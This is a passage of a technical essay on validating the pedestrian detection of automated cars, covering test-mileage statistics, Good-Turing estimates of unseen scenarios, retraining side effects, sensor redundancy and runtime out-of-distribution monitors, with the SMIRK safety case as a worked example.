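where *A* is the highest acceptable rate and *α* is the tolerated chance of passing a system that is not good enough. With *α* = 0.05, the numerator is 3.0. To show a rate below 1 in 10 million hours, the team needs about 30 million event-free hours. A thousand test cars driving ten hours a day would take more than eight years. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, reaches a similar scale for one critical mishap per 100 million miles, which would take about a billion test miles, or some 25 round trips on every road in the world.

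Even a good car can easily fail this test. If its true rate is half the permitted one, it has only a 22% chance of completing the 30 million hours without an event. At a tenth of the permitted rate, the chance is 74%. Betschinske and colleagues explain that the team cannot simply extend the test after an event, because that would raise the chance of passing a bad system above *α*. Depending on how severe the event could have been, the team may have to modify the car and start a new test. A test planned from the start to allow one event would require about 47 million hours.

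The calculation assumes a constant rate and independent events. Neither assumption is quite true on the road, since a wet evening can bring several events within an hour. The driving must also cover the relevant scenarios, because thirty million hours in dry suburbs would give no information about rain in a city centre.

Testing a known triggering condition takes much less driving. The annex splits the rate of hazardous behaviour into the rate at which the triggering condition occurs and the probability that the car behaves hazardously when it does. Suppose traffic observations show, with 97.5% confidence, that a car meets the poncho, the bin and the wet road together at most once in 1,000 hours. About 370 staged encounters without a failure would show, with the same confidence, that the car fails to brake in less than 1% of such encounters. Together, these results put the rate of hazardous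 behaviour below 1 in 100,000 hours with at least 95% confidence. Showing this by driving alone would have taken 300,000 hours without an event.

Known scenarios take much less effort to evaluate than unknown ones because testers can't stage a condition that nobody has identified. Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce road testing, including simulation and statistical methods that use prior knowledge. All of them had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

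### The chance of meeting something new

A team can also estimate how likely the next scene is to contain something the team has never seen. The Good-Turing estimate of this probability is the number of types that occur exactly once in a sample, divided by the size of the sample. The method comes from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, and *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) traces it to their work on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War.

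Suppose the team draws 20,000 pedestrian encounters at random from real driving and sorts them by condition type, such as "loose rainwear" or "person on a ladder". If 30 types appear exactly once, the chance that the next encounter is of a new type is about 30/20,000, or 0.15%. This is because 30 of the 20,000 encounters are of a type not found among the other 19,999, and the next encounter should be of a new type about as often.

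For a fleet that passes 200,000 pedestrians a day, 0.15% is 300 encounters a day with types missing from the sample. Most of these encounters will be harmless, since the estimate covers all missing types, dangerous or not. The estimate also doesn't measure how many types are missing, because a few fairly common types and thousands of very rare ones can have the same total probability.

Finding a new type can raise the estimate. When a poncho first appears in the sample, the number of types seen once rises from 30 to 31, and when a second poncho appears, it falls back to 30. Repeated sightings are therefore evidence that the sample is nearly complete, while a steady flow of first sightings suggests otherwise.

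The 0.15% is a best estimate, but a safety argument needs an upper bound. A simple way to get one is to freeze the list of types and sample another 20,000 encounters. If 30 of these belong to no type on the list, the chance of meeting an unlisted type is below about 0.20% with 95% confidence.

The team must choose the size of the second sample in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a bound that remains valid however often testers check it and whenever they stop. Li, Hays and colleagues tried it on recorded sessions of AI coding agents, counting new kinds of failure. With correct labels for every session, it took 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. When an imperfect automatic judge did much of the labelling, the method needed 896 correct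 labels but 8,943 sessions. A vehicle would need a limit far below 10%, which would require much more data.

These figures depend on how the team sorts scenes into types. A broad type such as "rainwear" will soon have many examples in the sample. But if every combination of garment, object, road surface and light counts as a separate type, almost every scene is the first of its kind and the estimate approaches 100%. Li and colleagues suggest that a failure could count as new if the existing fixes would not address it. That rule is sensible for the poncho too, because a rain cape would then belong to the same type if the same retraining would fix both.

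*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to types that appear in the sample, but too rarely for reliable performance. These types belong in the estimate because a detector trained on only one example of a poncho has probably learned little about ponchos.

Like the 3/*T* bound, the Good-Turing estimate assumes that the scenes are independent and come from the same distribution as future driving. Twenty thousand consecutive frames at ten frames a second cover 33 minutes on the road, so seeing many types repeatedly in that time would be no evidence that the list of types is complete. If the test fleet drives in different places from the customers, reweighting can correct for the difference (Li et al.), but only if the team knows how the two distributions differ.

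### Software updates and a changing world

The 30 million hours apply to one version of the car in one operating environment. Koopman (2025) warns in a mailing-list post in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update and every change in the operating environment may invalidate earlier driving experience. A thousand cars that drive ten hours a day and receive new software every week collect 70,000 hours per version. Even if no event occurred in those hours, they would show only that the event rate is below about 1 in 23,000 hours.

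Retraining the detector on ponchos is such an update. It may fix the poncho failure but create another elsewhere. If the team replays old recordings through both versions and finds few differences, it has some reason to carry over the earlier evidence. But the recordings contain only scenes the cars have already met, and the new version may behave differently in others.

The Good-Turing estimate for condition types remains valid after a software update, because new software does not change what people wear or push across the street. The update does invalidate an estimate for kinds of failure, since those depend on the network. A change in the world, such as a new type of vehicle or expansion to another city, undermines both estimates. The team may later notice the change through its safety performance indicators, the measurements that UL 4600 uses to check whether a claim still holds.

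### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

Many developers hope to make a car safe by driving it, recording what goes wrong and fixing each problem. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman argues that this may never achieve acceptable safety because surprises on the road may have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which each one is extremely rare but there are so many that their total risk remains large.

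Koopman illustrates this with two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles, and the developer tests for a billion miles.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Seen during testing | All of them, about ten times each | About 1% of them |
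| After fixing everything seen | With luck, no surprises left | One surprise per 1.01 million miles |

In the second world, the developer fixes about a thousand problems, but the car is hardly safer. The surprise rate at the start of testing is the same in both worlds, so the developer can't tell them apart from that rate alone.

The Good-Turing estimate distinguishes these two worlds. In the first, almost every kind of surprise recurs, and hardly any appears only once. In the second, about 990 kinds appear only once in the billion miles, which predicts one new surprise per 1.01 million miles, as in Koopman's example. A developer therefore need not guess how heavy the tail is, at least if the test driving is representative. Koopman's slide has a question mark after "heavy tail distribution". If the same few problems keep recurring, fixing them one by one will work.

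Another reply is that one fix can cover many related surprises. A detector that learns to recognise people without visible legs may also handle ponchos, long coats and people behind bins. Suppose the 100,000 kinds fall into 1,000 groups of 100, and fixing one kind fixes its whole group. After a billion miles, the developer would have met about 63% of the groups, and the distance between surprises would rise to 2.7 million miles, a real improvement but a modest one for a billion miles of driving. With groups of ten, the distance would be only about 1.1 million miles.

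Developers can also search for rare failures. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes tools that use generative AI to find these failures and create targeted training from them. The tools cover more rare cases than driving does, but only cases they can generate. Retraining does not always remove the failures. In another example from Dietterich, a program altered the paths of other road users and increased collisions by 376%. Training on the altered cases lowered the collision rate only to 17.7%. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses.

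Another option is to respond to near misses before a similar case injures somebody. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, consider this a possible argument for safety if it accounts for rare cases that occur together. For example, a power cut could present a whole fleet with dark traffic lights at once, before anyone can learn from the first near miss.

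The car can also request help from a remote human assistant when it encounters something unfamiliar. Koopman thinks robotaxis currently need such assistants except in very restricted conditions. But the car has to detect that it needs help, and networks tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. For example, the detector that missed the person in the poncho would not have triggered a request.

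The heavy-tail argument is a convincing warning against using a long list of fixed bugs as evidence of safety. Fixing the poncho failure is still worthwhile, because it benefits the person on the wet street however many other kinds of surprise remain. Koopman also accepts that nobody has to catch every rare case, as long as the remaining risk is tolerable.

### From a vehicle-level target to the detector

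An acceptance criterion normally applies to the whole vehicle, for example as a maximum number of injuries per hour. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that a numerical criterion requires the team to quantify, or at least estimate, the components of the risk. One component is the pedestrian detector's performance, so the detector's developers need to know how many misses the vehicle can tolerate.

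*Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes how BMW developed its first level 3 system, criticises ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 for not clearly explaining how to break the vehicle-level criterion down into component targets. ISO 21448 suggests this breakdown for levels 3 and above, but it only mentions stochastic simulation and sensitivity analysis, which the paper considers essential. ISO/PAS 8800 takes the component targets as given.

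The gap matters less when a driver supervises the car. In one example from the framework, a lane-keeping system is allowed to fail once in 1,000 hours because the driver can correct it. By the 3/*T* bound, 3,000 hours without a failure are enough to show this, and the camera needs no separate target. For a level 3 traffic-jam system, the framework uses an illustrative rate for human drivers of 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours. Showing a lower rate through test driving alone would take about 20 million hours without such an injury. The framework uses the term "Approval Trap" for the situation where a developer builds the car first and then cannot drive it enough to prove it safe.

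Its solution is to test the components separately and combine the results. Suppose a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. The framework's estimates of their failure probabilities, which allow for the limited data, are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two sensors fail in the same encounter is about 1.1 in 100,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing the complete system as a black box would take about a hundred times as much data, or about 100,000 successful stops.

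The saving depends on that independence. If heavy spray blinds two of the sensors in one encounter in 10,000, the system fails at least nine times as often as the calculation predicts. Yet there is a 90% chance that 1,000 encounters would include no such case. To estimate the full system's total risk, the framework models the known influences on all the components, including shared influences such as weather, and simulates many random drives. It also measures how much each influence contributes, so the team can see where improvement or more data would help most.

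The criticism of ISO 21448 is largely fair. The standard's annexes give worked examples of how to split a target between a triggering condition and the car's response, or between redundant sensors, but not a procedure for a car with dozens of components that fail in the same weather. BMW's method goes further, though mainly for known scenarios. A simulation can vary only the influences that somebody has put into it, and by the framework's own account, no known approach can guarantee a complete list of hazards.

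## Mitigation by changing the system

A team can act only on hazards that someone has identified, such as the one involving the person in the poncho. Under the withdrawn predecessor of ISO 21448 (ISO, 2019), a change may be necessary when the triggering condition can lead to credible harm and the team cannot show that the risk is acceptable. Clause 8 of the current edition covers such changes as "functional modifications".

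### The measures in clause 8.3

In the 2022 edition, ISO sorts the measures into four groups. The examples in the middle column come from the 2019 text.

| Measure | Example | On the wet street at dusk |
|---|---|---|
| System modification | Better or relocated sensors, a second sensor technology, better algorithms or actuators | The detector learns to recognise people in loose rainwear |
| Functional restriction | A lane-keeping assistant intervenes less when it cannot detect the lane clearly | The car does not drive itself on wet streets at dusk |
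| Handing over authority | Clearer warnings before the driver takes over | The car asks the driver to take over when it rains at dusk |
| Addressing foreseeable misuse | A warning when the driver lets go of the steering wheel | The car checks that the driver is watching the road |

The last two groups mostly depend on a driver. The 2019 text covers levels 1 and 2, where there is always a driver, and gives the example of asking the driver to take over when a snowstorm blinds every sensor. A driverless car has to reach a safe state by itself. Even with a driver on board, the missed detection itself would not trigger a handover, so the car could hand over only in response to signs it can detect, such as rain and fading light.

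The groups also overlap. The 2019 text lists detecting a disturbed sensor, a form of runtime monitoring, as a system improvement, although the car may respond by restricting its function.

In *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) applied the 2019 text to a generic level 3 motorway system and proposed 126 example measures. For example, when lane markings are missing, such a system may follow the vehicle ahead, which is dangerous if that vehicle swerves. The proposed measure adds a later check that compares the vehicle's path with surrounding landmarks, without changing how the system detects lane markings. These measures are only suggestions, because Becker and colleagues did no simulation or testing. They consider a known unsafe scenario safe only after the manufacturer has built in the measure and demonstrated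 that it works.

### Options for a network

If the training set has too few people in ponchos, the obvious remedy is to record more of them. Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers data, and the August 2024 draft gives datasets their own life cycle, which runs from safety analysis and requirements through design, implementation, verification and validation to maintenance. The team should therefore start by adding "people whose clothing hides their arms and legs" to the data requirements. If it only adds the images, someone may drop them from the next version of the dataset without violating any requirement.

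*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same order. It describes AMLAS, a method for building a safety case for a learned component in six stages. When verification finds conditions in which the component violates its safety requirements, engineers first check whether the robustness requirements need to change, then gather more data.

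Recording people in the rain is slow, so the team may prefer augmentation, which creates new training images by altering existing ones. For example, the team could render ponchos onto pedestrians in recorded scenes. Annex G of the draft lists augmentation and robust learning as training measures. The team can also give the existing poncho images more weight. Abrecht and colleagues note that training normally weights every example equally, while safety engineers care more about some errors than others. Developers can correct for this by penalising dangerous errors more heavily or by showing the network the relevant images more often.

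If the network misses such people despite plenty of examples, a different architecture may help more, and clause 10 covers that choice. For example, a detector that combines several frames could recognize a person by their movement when the outline of their body is hidden. This is a bigger change than retraining, because the new network may fail where the old one did not.

The team could also leave the detector unchanged and add a second sensor or network. Annex G lists redundancy under its own heading. Another option is to make the planner more cautious. On the wet street at 50 km/h, the detector can miss fourteen frames in a row and the car will still stop in time. At 30 km/h the car needs only about 6 metres to stop, so the detector has 3.8 seconds to find the person and can miss 38 frames. The lower speed helps if the detector finds the person late. If it never finds them, the car still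 hits them, though at a lower speed.

### How far retraining reduces the failures

In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) retrained two driving models that take camera images and a navigation instruction and output a path. They reconstructed 140 real street scenes in 3D and inserted a pedestrian who steps out from behind a vehicle 1.1 to 2 seconds before a collision. They used 100 scenes for training and 20 for development decisions, and held back the other 20 for the final test. After each of five rounds, they measured which kinds of scenes the model still failed in and generated more of them for training.

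On the sealed scenes, the share of collision-free results rose from 0.261 to 0.579 for one model and from 0.390 to 0.765 for the other, so the failure rates fell by 43% and 61%. These gains came on fresh scenes, but the better model still planned a collision in almost a quarter of the cases.

Both models mainly learned to slow down before they reached the vehicle that hid the pedestrian, and their braking after the pedestrian appeared improved little. Slowing down early is the right response here, because a car doing 50 km/h on the wet street could not stop in the 1.1 seconds, or 15 metres, available. It would help less with the person in the poncho, who is in plain view of the camera. A team that wants better detection therefore has to measure it directly, because the collision rate can fall for other reasons.

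Luo and colleagues also tried the second model in a full-size vehicle without further training. It passed safely in four of five runs, compared with one of five before retraining. If retraining had made no difference, then given five successes in ten runs, at least four would fall in the second group by chance about 10% of the time. The result is encouraging, but ten runs are too few for a safety case.

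Other researchers report similar or larger gains. *DILLEMA* (2025) describes a tool that generates altered test images. Adding these images to the training data raised pedestrian recognition on simulated driving scenes from 38% to 62%. Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026), in *FuzzInsight*, altered photographs with effects such as fog, rain and blur until networks misclassified them. A traffic-sign network classified only 1.13% of these images correctly before retraining. Afterwards, it correctly classified 77.94% of failure images that it had not seen in training.

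That last figure probably overstates how well the repair would work on new signs. The researchers retrained the network on failures found with one search criterion and tested it on failures found with others. But every search started from the same 12,593 photographs, and with the best selection strategy each search used about 83% of them. The network was therefore often tested on an altered version of a photograph after training on another altered version of it. In the poncho example, this would be like training on a person in rain and testing on the same person in fog.

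Gains on synthetic data can also almost disappear on real data. *Geometric Refinement and Distributional Alignment for Sim2Real Roadside LiDAR Detection* (2026) reports that learned components meant to refine a lidar detector's results cut the error on synthetic data by 75% to 88% but improved the real-world score by only 0.0015. If the team trains on rendered ponchos, it needs to test on at least some real ones.

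### What gets worse elsewhere

A network uses the same weights for everything it recognises, so repairing one failure can make it worse at recognising something unrelated. After repair, the traffic-sign network's error rate on ordinary photographs rose from 0.31% to between 2.3% and 3.4%, roughly seven to eleven times as high. The increase could be larger on new photographs, because the researchers measured it on the ones they had used to generate the failures.

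The variety of the failures used for retraining also matters. One search strategy kept reusing the same few photographs, only about 7% of those available. Vekariya and colleagues report that retraining on its failures lowered ordinary accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. A thousand variations of one wet street would therefore be a poor training set for teaching a network to recognise ponchos.

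*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo et al., 2025) compared 16 repair methods on five sets of images. A method fixed more than 5% of the errors without reducing accuracy in only 11 of 63 cases. Methods that retrain or fine-tune the whole network did best, but they fixed only 14.82% of the errors on average. This is far below the gains for traffic signs, probably because the study tested the methods on each network's ordinary errors rather than on new cases of one known kind. Repairing failures in a specific condition seems much easier than improving a network in general.

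One method in the comparison fixed 36.49% of the errors but caused new errors on 12.39% of the test images. For a network that starts out 65.5% correct, as one in the study did, the fixes would correct 12.6% of all images, so the new errors would almost cancel the gain in accuracy. Another method used HUDD, the tool that groups failures by heatmap, to choose images for retraining. It often improved accuracy but consistently made the networks easier to fool with small, deliberate changes to the image.

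The clearest evidence of such side effects comes from models small enough to check completely. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) reports tests on every permitted input. For one task, extra training examples removed every failure among 335,922 inputs. For sorting short lists, with 19,530 possible inputs, one training recipe corrected all five lists it targeted but increased the total number of failures, probably because repeated difficult examples had displaced other training examples. A team that adds many images of ponchos to its dataset could cause the same damage without noticing, because it cannot check every street scene.

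A repair can also prevent collisions by making the car brake so often that it is useless. Luo and colleagues paired each scene with a control that had the same parked vehicle but no pedestrian. With the controls in the training data, the models braked unnecessarily in at most 1.3% of the control scenes. Without them, the collision-free rate rose to 0.944, but only because the model braked indiscriminately. A team that counted only collisions would have chosen this version. For the poncho case, the controls should include wet streets with bins, coats on railings and loose tarpaulins, but no people.

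Repairs can also interfere with each other. Success rates reached 0.897 and 0.667 when the researchers taught the two models to stop at stop signs, but only 0.599 and 0.358 when they started from the models already retrained for pedestrians.

*An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) describes a repair that broke nothing the network had previously got right, although it also warns that retraining does not always correct the intended defect. The engineers found the repair by trying 66 settings ten times each. With 660 attempts, the best result may be partly due to luck, so a team that searches this way should confirm the result on new data.

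### Redundancy and shared triggering conditions

A second channel avoids these side effects because the first network stays as it is. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 10% of pedestrians, and the car brakes if either detects one. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same person in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of encounters. In general, the probability is

*P*(both miss) = *P*(camera misses) × *P*(lidar misses, given that the camera misses)

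and the second factor is 10% only if a miss by the camera says nothing about the lidar. Fog breaks this assumption because its droplets scatter the light that both sensors need. The table shows an invented case in which fog is present in a tenth of encounters.

| | Share of encounters | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 10% | 82% | 82% | 67% |
| Clear air | 90% | 2% | 2% | 0.04% |
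| All encounters | 100% | 10% | 10% | 6.8% |

Each sensor still misses 10% overall, but together they miss 6.8%, almost seven times the 1% expected if their misses were independent. Adding the lidar removes only about a third of the camera's misses. It removes nearly all of those in clear air but fewer than a fifth of those in fog.

The team can check this without knowing how fog affects the sensors. In 1,000 encounters, the camera misses about 100 people, and the team counts how many of these the lidar also missed. The count would be about ten if the channels were independent, but it is about 68 for the channels in the table. The recordings must contain a realistic proportion of fog, because the misses in this example are independent in clear air and a team that tested only on clear days would find no problem. In 2019, ISO included an analysis of common limit conditions and dependent failures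 among its methods for planning such tests.

Two channels can also share a gap in their training data. Abrecht and colleagues point out that different sensors produce different data, but often under the same distribution of conditions in the operational design domain (ODD). If the crews recorded no data in the rain, neither the camera network nor the lidar network was trained on people wearing ponchos. A second network on the same camera has the same lens and lighting, and probably the same training images, so it is likely to miss many of the same people.

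Two sensors can miss the same person less often than they would if their failures were independent. If the camera missed people only in the dark and the lidar only in daytime spray, each could miss 10% of people, but they would never both miss the same person. The second channel should therefore be strong where the first is weak. Fog interferes less with radar than with cameras or lidar because radar waves are much longer than light waves. Radar may also detect the metal frame of the bin, but both sensors could still miss a person in a poncho without a bin.

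The results also depend on how the car combines the channels. If it brakes when either channel detects a person, it brakes for the false alarms of both. If it brakes only when both detect a person, it brakes for fewer false alarms but misses more pedestrians than either channel would alone. For example, if each channel independently misses 10% of pedestrians, the car misses 19%.

### What the team has to repeat

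After any of these changes, the team has to show that the car now handles the condition, that nothing else has become unacceptably worse, and that the safety argument describes the new system.

For the first, it needs fresh examples of the condition, because the images that revealed the failure are no longer independent evidence. If they went into the training set, the network may have memorised them. *Toward Efficient Testing of Graph Neural Networks via Test Input Prioritization* (2025) describes this problem for another kind of network, and measures the improvement on a separate set after moving some test items into the training data.

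Even if the team keeps the failed images out of the training set, the network's score on them is not fully reliable. The team uses the images to choose the remedy, so if it tries ten versions and keeps the one that does best on them, that version's score will be too optimistic. The images are also a biased sample, because the team collected them because the network failed on them. Suppose a fifth of them are borderline cases that the network has an even chance of getting right each time it is trained. Retraining that improves nothing overall would then correct about a tenth of the failures by chance. It would also break about as many cases that used to pass, but those are not in the sample.

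The old failures remain useful as regression tests, which check that earlier functions and repairs still work. If the new detector misses the person in the original poncho scene, the repair has failed, but finding that person is little evidence that it will detect other people in ponchos. The 2019 text calls for retesting the conditions behind these failures on every release if they caused potentially hazardous behaviour.

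The team should divide its data by person, garment and street before the repair starts, so that the fresh examples are independent. Dividing by frame would not achieve this, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Luo and colleagues split their scenes by recording and did not base any decisions on the held-out scenes. If the new detector misses nobody in 300 independent encounters with people in loose rainwear, the team can say with 95% confidence that it misses people in fewer than 1% of such encounters.

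For the regression tests, the team should run the old and new versions on the same recordings and count how many cases improved and how many got worse, because an average can hide the losses. With the images from *DILLEMA*, the overall score on the original test set rose from 85.32% to 88.76%, but the results for roads and vehicles became slightly worse. The team also has to repeat the tests of the whole car, since a detector that finds more people may produce more false alarms and make the car brake in the wrong place.

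The 2019 text allows a smaller scope of testing if the team gives a proper rationale. A smaller scope is easier to justify after changing one function in conventional software than after retraining a network, which may alter millions of weights that every detection depends on. Adding a radar or using a slower planner leaves the detector's own test results valid, but the team must still test how the parts work together.

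The safety argument has to change as well. Subclause 8.4 of ISO 21448 covers updating the specification and design information after a modification. The draft of ISO/PAS 8800 groups retraining with revalidation, reapproval and redeployment under one heading. In AMLAS, the evidence from each stage supports part of the safety case, so retraining on ponchos affects the evidence about the data, the training and the verification. If the team updates only the test score, the safety case will combine the new network's results with a description of the old network's development.

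## Monitoring in the vehicle and across the fleet

Retraining may not fix every miss, and teams cannot retrain a network for a condition that testing has not revealed. They therefore often plan for "monitoring", which can mean two different activities. A runtime monitor in the vehicle detects unreliable inputs or outputs and starts a safe response within seconds. Field monitoring collects data from the whole fleet over months to check whether the safety argument still holds. In the example of the person in the poncho on the wet street at dusk, a runtime monitor has about 1.4 seconds to help. Field monitoring is too slow to protect that person but may help protect others later.

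### How an out-of-distribution detector decides

Many runtime monitors are out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors. They calculate an anomaly score for each input and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The simplest method, which Henriksson and colleagues use as their baseline, takes the score from the network's own output. A classifier calculates a number *v* for each class and converts these numbers into probabilities:

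*P*(*j*) = *e*^(*v*ⱼ) / Σᵢ *e*^(*v*ᵢ)

The anomaly score is 1 minus the largest probability. If the numbers for "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "lamp post" are 4, 1 and 0, the largest probability is 94% and the score is 0.06. If they are 2, 1.5 and 1, the largest probability is 51% and the score is 0.49. With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor accepts the first result and rejects the second.

Monitoring a detector's confidence works only when the detector produces an output. A pedestrian detector that misses someone draws no bounding box, so there is no confidence score to check. Other methods examine the image or the activity inside the network. One uses an autoencoder to rebuild the image and treats a large difference from the original as a sign of unfamiliar input.

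A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also rejects more familiar ones. At ten images a second, a car processes 36,000 images an hour, so a false alarm rate of 1% means 360 false alarms an hour. Many will come in bursts because successive images are similar, but passengers still would not tolerate a car that braked for each burst. The team can require five alarms in a row before the car reacts. This removes isolated false alarms but uses half a second of the 1.4 seconds available on the wet street.

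A detector's false alarm rate is easier to measure than the share of unfamiliar inputs it will catch on the road. A team can measure false alarms on ordinary driving data, but *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) points out that nobody has a representative sample of everything outside a network's scope. A team can use particular sets of unfamiliar images to compare detectors, but not to work out what share each will catch on the road.

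### What the car does on an alarm

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) lists three kinds of response. The car can make a controlled stop, switch to a backup such as a simpler controller without AI, or continue more cautiously by slowing down, leaving more distance and alerting the driver.

The right threshold for a monitor depends on the response it triggers. Emergency braking on a clear road can cause a rear-end collision, so a monitor that triggers it must almost never raise a false alarm. If the car only slows from 50 to 30 km/h, a false alarm delays it by a few seconds, and the team can use a much more sensitive setting. But slowing down prevents the car from hitting a person only if the detector then finds that person in time.

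In research on image classifiers, the usual response to a doubtful image is to reject it and give no answer. A moving car can't do that, because if it ignores the image, it continues at the same speed, just as it would if the road were clear.

### Supervisors tested on small pictures

Henriksson and colleagues argue that the SOTIF process should lead to a safety requirement for a "supervisor", their term for a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs. In an earlier study, they found that better-trained networks were easier to supervise. For example, as one network's accuracy rose from 89.8% to 94.6%, the baseline supervisor's score for separating familiar from unfamiliar pictures rose from 0.82 to 0.87. This score is the probability that the supervisor ranks a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture as more anomalous than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

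The larger study tested three supervisors on four networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The unfamiliar inputs were photographs from Tiny ImageNet, pictures of house numbers, and random noise. The researchers set each threshold so that the supervisor caught 95% of the unfamiliar inputs, then measured how many familiar inputs it rejected. The table shows the lowest and highest results across all networks and supervisors.

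| Unfamiliar inputs | Familiar pictures rejected |
|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet photographs | 46% to 72% |
| House numbers | 10% to 67% |
| Random noise | 0.5% to 99.8% |

Some Tiny ImageNet classes also occur in CIFAR-10, so the Tiny ImageNet result partly understates how well the supervisors work. Random noise has no such overlap and should be the easiest case. But one of the four networks responded more strongly to noise than to the kind of photographs it was trained on, so its supervisors accepted the noise and flagged the photographs. A supervisor that works on one kind of unfamiliar input can therefore fail completely on another.

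Among networks whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, the separation score also varied by as much as 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 20% on house numbers. So if the team retrains its detector on ponchos, it should test the monitor again and probably choose a new threshold, even if the detector's accuracy has barely changed.

Street scenes differ greatly from small photographs of single objects. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) applies the idea to networks that label every pixel of a road image. It measures how far each pixel lies from what is typical for its class, and how many errors the monitor can remove for a given loss of usable pixels. Scoring each pixel matters for distant pedestrians. In a camera with a 45-degree view and 752 × 480 pixels, a person 40 metres away fills only about 0.15% of the image,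 so a score averaged over the whole image may hardly change when that person puts on a poncho.

### SMIRK and the construction worker

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a complete safety case for the learned component of a pedestrian emergency-braking system. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, on rural roads in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic. It works in this order:

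1. The radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds.
2. A neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian.
3. If the network finds one, an autoencoder checks whether the image is unlike the training data.
4. A set of simple rules checks that the result is physically plausible. For example, pedestrians do not fly.
5. If every check succeeds, the car brakes.

An OOD alarm in SMIRK therefore *prevents* braking. This design comes from the hazard analysis, which covers missed pedestrians and braking for something that is not a pedestrian. SMIRK assists a driver, who can brake if the system misses someone but can do nothing about sudden unnecessary braking. The same design would be dangerous in a driverless car, because nobody is there to brake. The alarm also cannot help the person in the poncho, because the autoencoder runs only after the network has found a pedestrian.

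Borg and colleagues trained the network on three simulated people: a man in casual clothes, a man in business clothes and a woman in business casual. An independent team then tested it on a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker, along with cubes and pyramids, which should not trigger braking.

| Result on the verification data | Network alone | With the OOD detector | Limit |
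|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% | 0.1% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 165 (0.18%) | 2,927 (3.2%) | 7% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% | 3% |

The OOD detector rejected every cube and pyramid, as the team had intended, and without it the system would have exceeded the limit for false detections. But it also discarded 2,762 correct detections of people, all within 50 metres. About 92% of these were of the construction worker, the only man in the verification data. Misses of the worker rose from 54 to 2,600, while misses of the woman rose only from 74 to 87. The likely explanation is that nobody in the training data wore work clothes, so the detector rejected images of the worker as unfamiliar even though the network had recognised him.

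The developers could not have foreseen this from their own test set, which contained a woman and a man in fairly ordinary clothes. On that set, the OOD detector raised misses within 50 metres only from 173 to 193.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements. This is true of the limits in the table, but the written requirement for sequences is stricter. In 99% of five-image sequences, the system must not miss a pedestrian in more than one image. The network alone met this easily, but with the OOD detector, 2.3% of sequences had more than one miss. In tests of the complete system, SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. Only four of those scenarios included the worker, so the tests are weak evidence that the monitor's mistakes are harmless.

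### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

The network in SMIRK was right about an unusual person, but it can also be wrong about an ordinary one, and an OOD detector will not flag that error. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) concludes from such cases that researchers have been testing monitors for the wrong ability. A car's monitor needs to detect when the network's output is wrong, and the input's resemblance to the training data is only a clue to that.

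They call the set of inputs on which a network *f* is correct its model scope:

*D* = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = *Ω*(*x*)}

where *Ω*(*x*) is the right answer. An ideal monitor raises an alarm for every input outside this set and for no others. The set depends on the particular network, so a second network trained on the same data needs a different monitor. A definition based on the training distribution ignores this, and its boundary is also vague. When the researchers brightened photographs in steps, one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%. Nobody can say objectively at which step the pictures became out of distribution, but anyone with the right labels can count the errors.

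To test whether this matters in practice, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, one that flags every unfamiliar image and no familiar one. They combined 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two types of network. Even when the unfamiliar images showed classes the network did not know, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most experiments. It did worse on images with added blur or altered brightness, and on images manipulated to fool the network. They also compared six real monitors and found that the monitors ranked differently for detecting unfamiliar images than for detecting errors.

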